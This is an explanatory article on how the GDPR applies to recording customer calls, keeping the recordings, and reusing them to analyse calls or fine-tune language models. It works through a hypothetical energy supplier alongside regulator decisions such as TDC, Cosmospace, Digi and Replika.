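# Recorded customer conversations, language models and data-protection rights under the GDPR

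## What does the GDPR regulate when a customer call reaches a language model?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs how organisations handle information about people. It has applied since May 2018 and binds companies, public bodies and almost anyone else who uses such information outside purely private life. Companies that sell to consumers have long recorded telephone calls to prove what a customer agreed to or to coach their staff. Many now pass the recordings to language models, programs that analyse and produce text, and some train such models further on their own conversations. The GDPR applies to these uses because the calls contain information about people, although it has no chapter on language models.

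The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, and Article 4 defines both terms. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the "data subject". A name identifies someone, and so may a customer number or a combination of details. Processing means any operation on personal data, including recording, storage, retrieval, use and erasure, which covers almost everything a company can do with a recorded call. The regulation applies to a company established in the EU wherever the processing takes place, even if the company sends the audio to a server in another part of the world.

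### One call, from recording to deployment

A hypothetical energy supplier records 1.2 million customer calls a year. One customer calls about a bill that has doubled. She gives her name, address and account number, explains that she has lost her job, and asks the supplier not to cut off the power because her father, who lives with her, uses a dialysis machine at home. The agent is curt with her at first, then offers a payment plan.

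The telephone system writes an audio file and attaches the caller's number, the time, the length of the call and the agent's staff number. That file already holds personal data about three people: the customer's identity, finances and voice; the agent's voice and conduct at work; and the illness of a man who did not speak on the call. The *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree common guidance, point out that a voice can also reveal the speaker's sex or age. The guidelines deal with devices such as smart speakers, but a voice on a telephone line reveals much the same information.

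Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into text. The supplier now has two versions of the conversation, and the written one is far easier to search because anyone with access can find the mention of the dialysis machine by typing a word. If the software writes "fifty" where the customer said "fifteen", the wrong figure is still information about her. Both versions go into an archive, and keeping them there is processing even if nobody opens them.

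Next the supplier sends the transcript to a language model and instructs it to summarise the call, identify the reason for it, judge the customer's mood and score the agent. The output contains statements that nobody on the call made, such as "risk of non-payment: high" or "empathy: 2 out of 5". These are also personal data. The EDPB's voice guidelines include inferred data alongside data that people provide and data that a system observes about them. Some of this is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person; its examples include economic situation, health and performance at work. A single automated summary can therefore profile both the customer and the agent.

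Some months later the supplier wants a model that drafts replies using its own tariffs and tone. Its data team goes back to one month's archive of 100,000 calls, picks out conversations that ended well, removes names and account numbers, and arranges the remaining text into pairs of questions and good answers. Reviewers may listen to some of the audio to correct the transcripts, which the EDPB found to be common among providers of voice assistants. Searching, listening, editing and combining all count as processing. Removing the names may leave the data only pseudonymised, meaning that someone with separately held information can still connect them to a person. It is difficult to say how far redaction must go before the GDPR stops applying.

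The team then fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the smaller, more specific set of selected text. Finally, the supplier deploys the model in a chat window or on the agents' screens, where it drafts answers to new customers' questions. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board's main text on AI models, gives a nearly identical example of a customer-service system built on a model trained on past conversations.

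### Training a model and running one

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. To set the weights during training, software gives the model the start of a real piece of text and compares its prediction with what actually follows. Suppose a transcript contains "my bill has gone up" and the model, given the first four words, assigns "up" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The software calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. Training repeats this over the whole dataset. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from a model that has already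 been trained.

Training on a customer's call changes the model's weights but does not store the call as a separate file. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how people complain about bills or how to word a polite refusal. But the EDPB warns in its opinion that information from the training data, including personal data, may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that someone may be able to extract it. Deciding whether a given model still holds personal data therefore requires evidence about that model.

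Using a model to summarise a call transcript does not change its weights, so the supplier could summarise all 1.2 million calls in a year with the same model. The transcript and summary may still remain in the logs of whichever company operates the model, and if that company later trains on its logs, it starts a new use of the same conversation. Many customer-service systems also look up the caller's file and add it to the model's input, so an answer that mentions her payment plan may come from an ordinary database, where the supplier can correct or delete the entry.

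The EDPB makes a similar distinction. Its "development phase" covers everything before a model goes into use, including collecting and preparing training data, and its "deployment phase" covers use and whatever follows. The board concedes that the phases overlap in practice, since a company may fine-tune a model that is already in use. If the energy supplier's customer accepts that software summarises her call, she has not also accepted that the call becomes training material.

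### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which in the example is the energy supplier. The telephone provider and the company hosting the language model would normally be processors, which handle the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and each processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, must help the controller answer people who exercise their rights, and must delete or return the data when the service ends, as the controller chooses.

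These roles depend on what a company does with the data, whatever role the contract gives it. The EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants give the example of a bank whose customers manage their accounts through another company's voice assistant. The bank is the controller for that service, and the assistant's designer is its processor. If the designer then uses the conversations to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that use. A model provider would likewise become a controller if it trained its general product on the energy supplier's calls for its own purposes. The customer would then have two controllers to deal with, and a request she sent to one would not automatically cover the data held by the other. Where two organisations decide on the purposes and means of processing together, they are joint controllers, and she may send her request to either.

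### Principles and legal bases

Article 5 sets out principles that apply at every stage of processing the call. The supplier must process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently, so callers should be able to find out what happens to their recordings. It must collect data for stated purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). It must hold no more data than those purposes need (data minimisation), keep them accurate and secure, and store them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows these principles (accountability), so a company that cannot trace where its training set came from has a compliance problem even if nobody has shown a leak.

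Processing also needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- consent, meaning a free, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement;
- necessity for a contract with the person, as when the supplier uses a meter reading to prepare a bill;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- someone's vital interests, for instance when a caller reporting a gas leak stops responding;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
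- a legitimate interest of the controller or of someone else, unless the interests or rights of the data subject override it.

The EDPB's opinion stresses that there is no ranking among the GDPR's legal bases and that the controller has to identify the right one. The controller has to do this for each purpose, so a basis that covers recording a call as proof of a new contract does not automatically cover fine-tuning. For training, the debate is mainly about legitimate interest and consent.

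### Sensitive subjects and the sound of a voice

Article 9 gives stronger protection to special-category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual life. It prohibits processing such data unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. The list includes explicit consent and the defence of legal claims, but not legitimate interest. The controller needs an exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Even a mention of the father's dialysis machine raises this issue, because it concerns his health.

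A supplier cannot know in advance which callers will mention an illness. If only one call in a hundred did, that would still make 12,000 recordings a year. According to the EDPB's opinion, the EU Court of Justice considered mixed data in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that where a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. The case concerned a social network, not call centres, but the court's reasoning poses a difficulty for anyone who plans to train a model on a raw call archive.

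The GDPR defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms someone's unique identification, and Article 9 covers such data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. An ordinary call recording, kept to check what the parties agreed, does not meet this test even though it captures a voice. A voiceprint, which is a numerical model derived from a customer's speech, meets the test when the supplier's software compares later callers with it so that they can log in by voice. For this kind of identification, the EDPB's voice guidelines require explicit consent and an alternative method for people who refuse.

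The same guidelines also call voice data "inherently biometric", which is hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 4. The phrase makes little difference for a normal call, because the board also applies Article 9 only when voice data are used to identify the speaker or are sensitive for some other reason. Software that labels the two sides of a conversation "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" also seems to fall outside the biometric rule, at least until someone uses its measurements to establish who is talking. The words are a separate matter, and a remark about dialysis is health data in both the audio and the transcript, whoever says it.

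### The rights of the people in the recording

The customer, the agent and the father are all data subjects, and each has rights against the controller. The table only summarises these rights, several of which have conditions and exceptions.

| Right | What the person can require |
| --- | --- |
| Information (Articles 13 and 14) | An explanation of who uses the data, why, on what legal basis and for how long |
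| Access (Article 15) | Confirmation that the controller processes their data, and a copy |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion on certain grounds, for example when the purpose no longer needs the data |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A halt to most uses, for example during a dispute about accuracy |
| Portability (Article 20) | A machine-readable copy of data they provided, if the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract |
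| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, unless the controller shows compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from significant decisions that software takes alone |
| Withdrawal of consent (Article 7) | An end, at any time, to processing that depends on their consent |

### Who decides what the rules mean

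Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, which investigates companies and hears complaints. When processing crosses borders, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment takes the lead. The energy supplier would mostly deal with its own national regulator, while a large American model provider with its European headquarters in Dublin would answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which staff examine companies' AI products before launch and recommend changes.

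The EDPB's guidelines and opinions are influential, but they are not legislation. The Irish authority requested the 2024 opinion because the national regulators had no common position on AI models. The EDPB expects regulators to take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate, but they still have to judge each model on its own facts. The opinion does not analyse special-category data, automated decisions or whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. A company with an archive of customer calls faces all three issues, so it cannot rely on the opinion alone.

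Only the Court of Justice can interpret the GDPR in a way that binds courts and regulators across the EU. On points it has not decided, a regulator's reading may be persuasive and a company would be unwise to ignore it, but a court can reject it. National law also matters because the GDPR lets member states add conditions for biometric and health data, among other things.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to alter (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They also backed a new article on AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the article would expressly allow the development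 and operation of AI models on the basis of legitimate interest, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks paused over divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the supplier must follow the current GDPR.

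## When may a company record customer conversations, and how long may it keep them?

The GDPR has no article on call recording, so its general rules determine which calls a company may record and how long it may keep them. Both depend mainly on the purpose of the recording. For example, an energy supplier's reasons for recording a call about a new contract might not justify recording one about a doubled bill.

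### Legal duties to record

A company has the strongest legal basis for recording when a law requires it, and the main EU example concerns investment services. Article 16(7) of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II, 2014) requires banks and brokers to record telephone conversations about client orders and about deals on their own account, including conversations meant to lead to a transaction that never happens. They must tell clients about the recording beforehand and may not take telephone orders from clients they haven't told. They must keep the recordings for five years, or for up to seven if the financial regulator asks, and give the client a copy on request. They don't need the client's consent to record, so a client who doesn't want to be recorded has to place the order some other way.

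The duty to record depends on what the call is about. For example, MiFID II does not require a bank to record a client's call about a lost card. Article 6(3) of the GDPR also requires the obligation to come from EU or national law, so a company's own policy or a contract with a business partner does not count. No EU-wide duty of this kind covers energy suppliers, although national rules on telephone sales may impose one.

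### Proof of what the parties agreed

A company with no legal duty to record may still want a recording in case it later needs to show what a customer accepted. Denmark's supervisory authority, Datatilsynet, allows this without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, but only after an assessment of the particular case. Datatilsynet explained in a November 2019 letter written for a parliamentary answer, *Bidrag til besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 39 (BEU Alm. del)*, that it asks whether the company has a genuine business need to document the conversation and whether a less intrusive method, such as writing to the customer afterwards, would reasonably do. It may also take into account that both parties are professionals and that recording is customary between them. These two factors help a commodities trader more than an energy supplier whose callers are mostly households.

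*Recorded telephone conversations for the establishment of a contract*, by the data-protection consultancy Aphaia, summarises the French authority's stricter guidance, under which a company must demonstrate that it has no other way to prove the contract. Many consumer businesses would find this hard, because EU consumer law already requires a trader to confirm a telephone contract on paper, by email or in some other durable form. A supplier could reply that its confirmation email doesn't show what its agent promised, so if a customer says the agent quoted a fixed price for two years, only the recording can settle the matter. This argument has some force, but it supports recording little beyond the sales conversation.

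In the call about the doubled bill, the first ten minutes cover a complaint, a job loss and a father's illness. The customer doesn't agree to anything until the agent offers a payment plan. A supplier that records calls to prove what was agreed therefore needs only the last few minutes, when the agent states the instalments and she accepts them. The agent could start recording at that point, or the supplier could send her the plan in writing and record nothing.

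### Staff training, from TDC to the 2024 guidance

The Danish authority has changed its position on recording calls to train customer-service agents. In April 2019 it decided a complaint against TDC, the country's largest telecoms company. TDC told callers that it might record them for training, but when one customer asked the agent to stop the recording, the agent said it could not be turned off. TDC argued that improving its customer service was a legitimate interest. The authority rejected the argument and found a breach of the GDPR, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *Denmark DPA Rules on How GDPR Applies to Voice Recordings* (2019).

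Accounts of the order differ. Fox Rothschild's *Danish DPA*, which describes the same facts without naming TDC, reports that the company had to stop recording for training until it had a technical way to obtain callers' consent. Bloomberg Law's *Telecom Voice Recording Ban Is Test Case for EU Privacy Rules* (2019) describes a ban on recording "for training or any other purpose" until TDC offered an opt-out or a way to consent. The narrower account is more plausible, since the authority accepted recording without consent, when done for proof, both before and after the case.

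Datatilsynet's rule, carried over from the law before the GDPR, was that recording for training should rest on consent "as a starting point". It did not rule out that a legitimate interest might be enough in very special circumstances. Ballard Spahr's conclusion that training could not be a lawful ground at all was therefore also too broad.

Two complaints from the autumn of 2019 then raised the question in cross-border cases. In the first, a Danish customer objected that Apple had recorded a call to its customer service. The Irish Data Protection Commission led the investigation because Apple's main EU establishment is in Ireland. More than four years later, the Danish Data Protection Agency closed the case with a letter to the customer. The letter, *Final Decision pursuant to Article 60 (8) GDPR* (2024), found that Apple had validly relied on legitimate interest. It refers to an attached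 Irish statement for the reasons and does not mention what choice callers had, so on its own it is weak support for a company whose customers cannot refuse recording.

The other complaint began in Bavaria and ended in a settlement, described in the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2022). A customer objected to the recording of his calls to a company whose name is redacted. The company offered to call him back on an unrecorded line but first asked for his name, email address and telephone number, and he complained about that too. The company maintained that legitimate interest covered recordings for training and evaluation, explained why it needed the contact details, and erased every recording of him. The complaint then lapsed, almost three years after the calls, and the regulator never ruled on whether the company's legal basis was valid.

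On 3 April 2024 the Danish authority adjusted its November 2020 guidance on recording telephone calls. DataGuidance's *Denmark* reports that it did so in light of recent European developments, and the Apple decision three months earlier was presumably one of them. Under the revised guidance, consent is no longer the default, and a company may record calls for staff training on the basis of legitimate interest if callers can opt out. It may record only calls that it will use, because a recording nobody listens to doesn't contribute to training and so fails the necessity requirement. If the energy supplier's coaches review 2,000 calls a month, the supplier has no grounds for recording all 100,000.

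The change makes only a limited practical difference. TDC would probably still lose on the same facts, since its customer asked to opt out and the agent could not let him. A company now has a lawful way to record calls without each caller's consent, but it still needs a telephone system that can stop recording when a caller says no. Regulators in other countries may still expect consent.

The guidance also keeps the rule that silence is not consent. The GDPR defines consent as a statement or a clear affirmative action, and a customer who hears "this call may be recorded" and stays on the line has given neither. She may have missed the announcement or have no other way to get her power restored. A company that relies on consent must therefore treat silence as a refusal and leave the recording off. One that relies on legitimate interest may record a caller who says nothing, but it should not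 say that she consented. If 60% of callers ignored the question, a consent system would leave at most 40% of calls available for training, whereas an opt-out system would lose only the calls of those who actively declined.

### Systematic recording and the Cosmospace fine

Cosmospace, which sold clairvoyance by telephone, recorded all calls between its clairvoyants, customers and switchboard operators. According to *Online clairvoyance* (2024), the French data-protection authority CNIL's own account of the case, the company said it did this for quality control and training, to prove that customers had taken out a contract and that the company had performed it, to answer legal requests, and to protect human life. CNIL's sanctions committee found that none of these reasons justified recording every call in full, and that the company had breached the principle of data minimisation.

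The committee set a narrower practice for each purpose. Cosmospace should have recorded only a sample of calls for quality and training. For proof, it should have recorded only the parts of calls between operators and customers or prospects that clearly concerned concluding the contract. If a caller was in distress, an employee could start the recording manually. An energy supplier could do the same when a caller reports a gas leak.

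Cosmospace argued that the whole conversation was evidence because all of it led up to the customer's agreement. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bilan de l'activité contentieuse de la CNIL en 2024* (2025), this argument failed because the relevant part is the moment when the customer accepts the price, the length of the service and the other terms after hearing them. For training, the authority held that occasional, random recording would serve the same purpose less intrusively.

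The €250,000 fine covered call recording as well as marketing without valid consent, excessive retention of customer data and the collection of sensitive data without explicit consent. The database that Cosmospace shared with a sister company held data on more than 1.5 million people.

The finding on sensitive data matters to ordinary call centres. Customers had told the clairvoyants about their health, religion and sex lives, and CNIL found that volunteering such information does not amount to explicit consent. By the same reasoning, the energy customer who mentions her father's dialysis machine has not consented to a recording of his illness, and neither has he. Article 9 has an exception if the supplier needs that passage for a legal claim, but none for coaching staff, so the supplier should pause the recording or leave such calls out of its training sample unless it obtains explicit consent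 from the people concerned.

Although they start from different points, neither the Danish guidance nor the French decision lets a company record every call just because a few may turn out to be useful. The Danish guidance puts more weight on the caller's choice, and the French decision puts more on how much the company records. To satisfy both, the energy supplier would select a random tenth of its calls before they begin, offer those callers an opt-out, and leave the rest unrecorded. Recording every call and deleting nine-tenths the next morning would not be enough, because making a recording is already processing.

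Language models can make the rule that a company may record only what it will use less restrictive. Human reviewers can listen to a few thousand calls a month, but software can score all 100,000, so the supplier could say that it uses every one. That would formally answer the Danish objection, but to answer the French one, the supplier would still have to explain why it could not assess its agents' performance from a sample.

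### Notices, agents and secrecy laws

Whatever the legal basis, the company must tell people about the recording before it starts. Ius Laboris, an international alliance of employment-law firms, describes a case in which the Danish data-protection authority severely criticised an employer that had recorded conversations with an employee. The authority held that, except in special circumstances, the information must be given in immediate connection with the conversation and before the recording begins. A website notice that the caller has never seen does not meet that standard.

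Article 13 of the GDPR requires more information than fits comfortably in a phone greeting, so companies usually play a short announcement and provide a longer notice elsewhere. The supplier's announcement might run: "We are recording this call to train our staff and will delete it after three months. Press 2 if you do not want this. You will get the same service." The caller then knows the purpose and the retention period, and she can refuse by pressing one key, with no loss of service. Asking for an email address and a later callback, as the company in the Bavarian complaint did, makes refusing harder than accepting.

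The recording notice on pension.dk, from a Danish pension provider, has a common weakness in that it does not state which legal basis applies to which purpose. It gives documentation and training as the purposes, then lists contract, legal obligation and legitimate interest together as the legal bases, along with the Article 9 exception for legal claims. The recordings can include health information and national identity numbers. The exception for legal claims fits a record of what the provider agreed with a member, but it is hard to see how it covers training. The provider also automatically saves a written summary of each call and links it to the member's file, so a caller who wants to know how long the provider keeps what she said has to ask about the summary as well as the audio.

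Agents also need notice that their calls are recorded. In France, according to the employment-law site LégiSocial, an employer must consult staff representatives and inform employees before it installs a recording system, and staff need a technical means of excluding private calls, such as a key they press before dialling. Denmark's justice ministry, Justitsministeriet (2025), says that employment law and agreements with trade unions may add conditions. It also tells anyone planning audio recordings to first assess the risks to the people recorded and, if the risk is high, to consider whether a full data-protection impact assessment is necessary.

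A recording that complies with the GDPR may still be illegal under other laws. The EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications. It exempts business recordings only if the law authorises them and they are made as evidence of a transaction or another business communication. Germany's Criminal Code makes the unauthorised recording of words not spoken in public an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. Companies there usually ask for consent, even where the Danish guidance would accept an opt-out.

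In France, Article 226-1 of the Criminal Code punishes the recording of private or confidential speech without the speaker's consent. The deputy Alain Suguenot, in *Question écrite n° 17430*, complained to the justice minister that companies get round the article by announcing that they may record a call and then recording it regardless. The article presumes consent when someone records openly and the other person could have objected but did not. A customer's silence can therefore protect a company from prosecution in France without counting as consent under the GDPR. A supplier with customers in several countries has to check each country's secrecy law before it uses one recording system for all of them.

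### Retention periods and the size of the archive

The GDPR sets no number of days or years for keeping a recording. The company must choose a period that fits its purpose and be able to defend it. For a steady flow of calls, the size of the archive follows from three figures:

recordings held = calls per month × share recorded × months kept

The energy supplier receives 100,000 calls a month. The table gives the number of recordings it would hold once each policy had run for its full period. The 5% share of calls in which a customer agrees to something is assumed for the example.

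| Policy | Calculation | Recordings held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every call, three months | 100,000 × 3 | 300,000 |
| 10% quality sample, three months | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 |
| 10% quality sample, six months | 10,000 × 6 | 60,000 |
| Calls with an agreement (5%), five years | 5,000 × 60 | 300,000 |
| Every call, five years | 100,000 × 60 | 6,000,000 |

A three-month limit gives coaches time to pick out calls, discuss them with agents and see whether the next month's calls go better. Three months is not a legal threshold. LégiSocial reports that the French authority recommends keeping staff-training recordings for at most six months, and the written reports that supervisors make from them for at most a year. Even if kept for six months, the supplier's 10% sample would amount to only 1% of the five-year archive.

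An archive of several million recordings can be lawful. Holst, Advokater's *GDPR decisions* (2021) describes a Danish case about an on-call doctors' service that had kept some 7.5 million recorded calls since January 2013. The service wanted to keep them for ten years, like medical records. The Danish authority ruled that the recordings were not part of the medical record. It accepted five years, however, because patients can complain about their treatment for up to five years and the recordings document what the doctor advised. It ordered the service to erase everything older. If the calls had been spread evenly over the eight years before the decision, about 4.7 million would have remained.

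The energy supplier could defend its 6 million recordings in the same way only if it had a comparable reason to keep each of them. Any call to an on-call doctor may contain advice that a patient later disputes, but most calls to an energy company concern meter readings, opening hours or a change of address, and are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The general limitation period, which is three years in Germany and five in France, might justify keeping recorded agreements for as long as a claim is possible. In the example, that means 300,000 recordings over five years, or fewer if written confirmations are sufficient. A legal duty to keep recordings would be a stronger reason. An investment firm, for example, must keep its order calls for five years whether or not anyone complains. Neither reason applies to the other 95% of the supplier's calls.

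Staff training cannot justify the figure either. An agent learns little from a call that a colleague took four years ago, under tariffs that no longer exist. The supplier also could not keep every call in case one later led to a dispute. When a customer complains, it can keep the relevant recording until the matter ends and delete the others on schedule. In a case about customer data in general, not recordings, CNIL required Cosmospace's sister company Telemaque to select the data it needed for litigation and move it to an archive with restricted access. If the supplier did the same, its legal staff, but not its training department, could open a five-year-old recording of a contract.

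The limits must also cover copies. A transcript contains the same words as the audio, so deleting the sound file after three months achieves little if the text stays searchable for five years. The supplier needs deletion dates for the audio, the transcript and the automated summary, and must apply them to backups and to copies held by its processors. The possibility that the 6 million calls might one day be used to train a language model is not a present purpose, so it cannot justify keeping them for five years or any other period. A definite plan to train a model would supply a purpose, but the supplier would still have to show that it may use the recordings for that purpose.

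## May recordings made for service or proof be reused to train a model?

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may reuse recorded calls for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the one for which it made the recordings. Otherwise it needs the customers' consent or a law that provides for the new use. The company first has to establish why it recorded the calls, then whether training a model is a different purpose and, if so, whether the two are compatible.

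The energy supplier cannot decide after recording a call what its original purpose was. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) that a company must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and must state them clearly. The best evidence of the original purpose is therefore the announcement callers heard and the privacy notice in force when the call was recorded.

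### "Recorded for training purposes"

Many companies announce that they record calls "for quality and training purposes". Companies were using this phrase long before they had language models, to mean that supervisors would use the calls to coach staff. The Danish rules on recording for training also concern customer-service staff. A data team might argue that fine-tuning a model is training too, but a caller who hears the phrase will probably imagine a new employee learning the job.

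The ambiguity does not help the supplier, because the GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and the controller to prove that they were. Coaching and fine-tuning also differ in ways that matter to the caller. A coach plays a call once or twice and the supplier deletes it after three months, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that the supplier may use for years.

A supplier is in a better position if it mentions model training from the start. According to *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), guidance on building training datasets from the French authority CNIL, a company needs no compatibility test for purposes it planned and told people about when it collected their data. This includes secondary purposes, such as letting a processor use the data to improve its algorithm, but each purpose must still be lawful in its own right.

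The supplier could therefore announce that it records calls "to train our staff and to improve the software that answers customers' questions". The new wording would cover only later calls, but the supplier keeps the recordings in its 10% quality sample for only three months. If it changed the announcement on 1 July, by 1 October it would have deleted the older recordings in the sample and would hold about 30,000 made under the new wording. A new announcement would not help a company that wants to train on agreements it has already recorded over five years.

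### The five factors

If training is a new purpose, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for the company to consider:

- the link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, in particular its relationship with the people concerned and what they could reasonably expect;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special-category data or data about criminal offences;
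- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list is not exhaustive, and the article does not set the weight of each factor. The CJEU explained that the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and that they keep later uses within people's legitimate expectations. They also leave the company some flexibility in managing its data.

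The EDPB has not explained how the factors apply to an archive of customer calls. Its 2024 opinion on AI models does not address compatibility. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, covers data that companies collect from outside sources and excludes an organisation's own data. The French guidance is more useful but not binding. CNIL's *Public consultation* (2024) says that controllers may depart from its recommendations if they can justify their choices. The Digi judgment is therefore the most authoritative source, although it does not concern AI.

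### Digi's test database

In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and, through an oversight, did not delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports the authority's view that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach.

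Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether the copy had complied with purpose limitation and storage limitation. Digi argued that the purpose had never changed, because the copy kept subscribers' data available while Digi corrected the errors. The authority saw testing as a separate purpose.

The CJEU held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", whatever the reason. It then gave the Hungarian court guidance on purpose limitation that favoured Digi. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and errors in the subscriber database could harm the service it had promised. Testing and repair therefore had a specific link to the contracts and were in line with what customers could expect. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the copying had harmed customers or that safeguards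 were missing, but the Hungarian court had to check this.

The Court was less favourable to Digi on storage, holding that a company may keep such a copy only for as long as it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the database was irrelevant.

The ruling on storage applies readily to a training set. Copying 30,000 calls into a new folder is further processing, even before the energy supplier's data team begins any training. The folder needs its own deletion date, tied to the end of training and testing. CNIL accepts that a company may keep a sorted set of training data for audits, such as checks for bias, if it restricts access, encrypts the data and pseudonymises or anonymises them as soon as possible. It does not accept keeping the data in case a dispute arises.

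The Court's ruling on purpose limitation is less helpful to the supplier. Digi copied customers' data to repair a system that already served them, whereas a supplier that fine-tunes an assistant is building something new. Digi could also undo its copying by deleting the test database, but deleting a training set does not reverse the changes that training has made to a model's weights. The Court had no reason to consider a use with such lasting effects.

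### Replika and the unstated purpose

The Italian authority directly addressed the use of conversations for training in its decision on Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes two ways in which Replika's American operator, Luka, used the conversations. For "Chatbot Interaction", Luka used a person's messages to produce replies to that person. For "Model Development", it took users' reactions, satisfaction ratings and short snippets of conversation, removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and fine-tuned its language model on the result.

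Luka told the authority in May 2023 that it relied on contract for the chat and on legitimate interest for developing the model. Users could not have learned this from the privacy policy in force on 2 February 2023, the date on which the authority assessed the service. The policy did not distinguish the two purposes and gave no legal basis for developing the model. It said only that Luka processed data where necessary for the service, with consent or where the law otherwise allowed it. Luka's impact assessment did separate the two purposes, but it did not explain why legitimate interest applied, and because it was undated, it could not prove that the company had chosen a legal basis in time.

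The authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. On training, it found that Luka had breached the lawfulness and transparency requirements. It did not decide whether developing the model was compatible with providing the chat, or whether contract and legitimate interest were valid legal bases, so the decision is not a precedent against fine-tuning on conversations. According to the press release, Garante privacy's *AI*, the authority opened a separate investigation into the model's training, and an appeal against the fine was pending in May 2025.

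An energy supplier could easily make the same mistake if its notice mentions only "providing and improving our services". The notice needs to list training separately, with its own legal basis, and be dated before the work starts.

### Three uses of the same recordings

Whether the recordings may be reused depends on what the supplier trains and for whom. The table applies the Article 6(4) factors to three plans, assuming that callers were told only that the supplier was recording them to coach staff.

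| Factor | Correct its own speech recogniser | Fine-tune its service assistant | Sell a general model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | Close: transcription errors affect customers' files | Moderate: the same service, through a new tool | Weak: a separate business |
| Context | Customers expect accurate records | Few expect their words to train a chatbot | Hardly anyone would expect it |
| Nature of the data | Short passages with names and amounts | Whole conversations, some about debt or illness | Whole conversations on every subject |
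| Consequences | Fewer wrong figures | The assistant might repeat a caller's details | Details might reach strangers through other companies |
| Safeguards | Small sample, prompt deletion | Selection, redaction, tests for leaks, an early opt-out | Similar, but the supplier cannot easily recall copies |
| Likely result | Compatible | Uncertain | Incompatible |

Correcting the speech recogniser is the reuse closest to the one in Digi. Suppose the recogniser keeps transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty", so that payment plans in customers' files show the wrong instalments. The supplier picks 400 recordings with this error, corrects the transcripts, retrains the recogniser and deletes the set. Customers benefit directly, and the GDPR already requires their data to be accurate. Retraining goes further than the testing in Digi, but a recogniser normally outputs the words in the audio it receives, so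 it is less likely than a text generator to reproduce what was said in an old call.

The result may change if an outside vendor owns the recogniser and wants to improve it for all its clients. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, CNIL considers that a cloud provider's reuse of a client's data to improve its services could be compatible with suitable safeguards in place, but that reuse for commercial prospecting would most likely not be compatible. The client cannot give general permission in advance, so the energy supplier would have to assess the vendor's particular plan and could not rely on a contract clause allowing "product improvement".

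There are reasonable arguments for and against using the recordings to train the service assistant. The supplier can argue that it recorded the calls to improve its answers to customers' questions, and that the assistant serves the same aim. This argument is stronger for the quality sample than for recordings kept as proof, which customers would expect to be used only in a dispute. It is weaker still for an investment firm, whose clients have to accept recording if they want to place orders by telephone.

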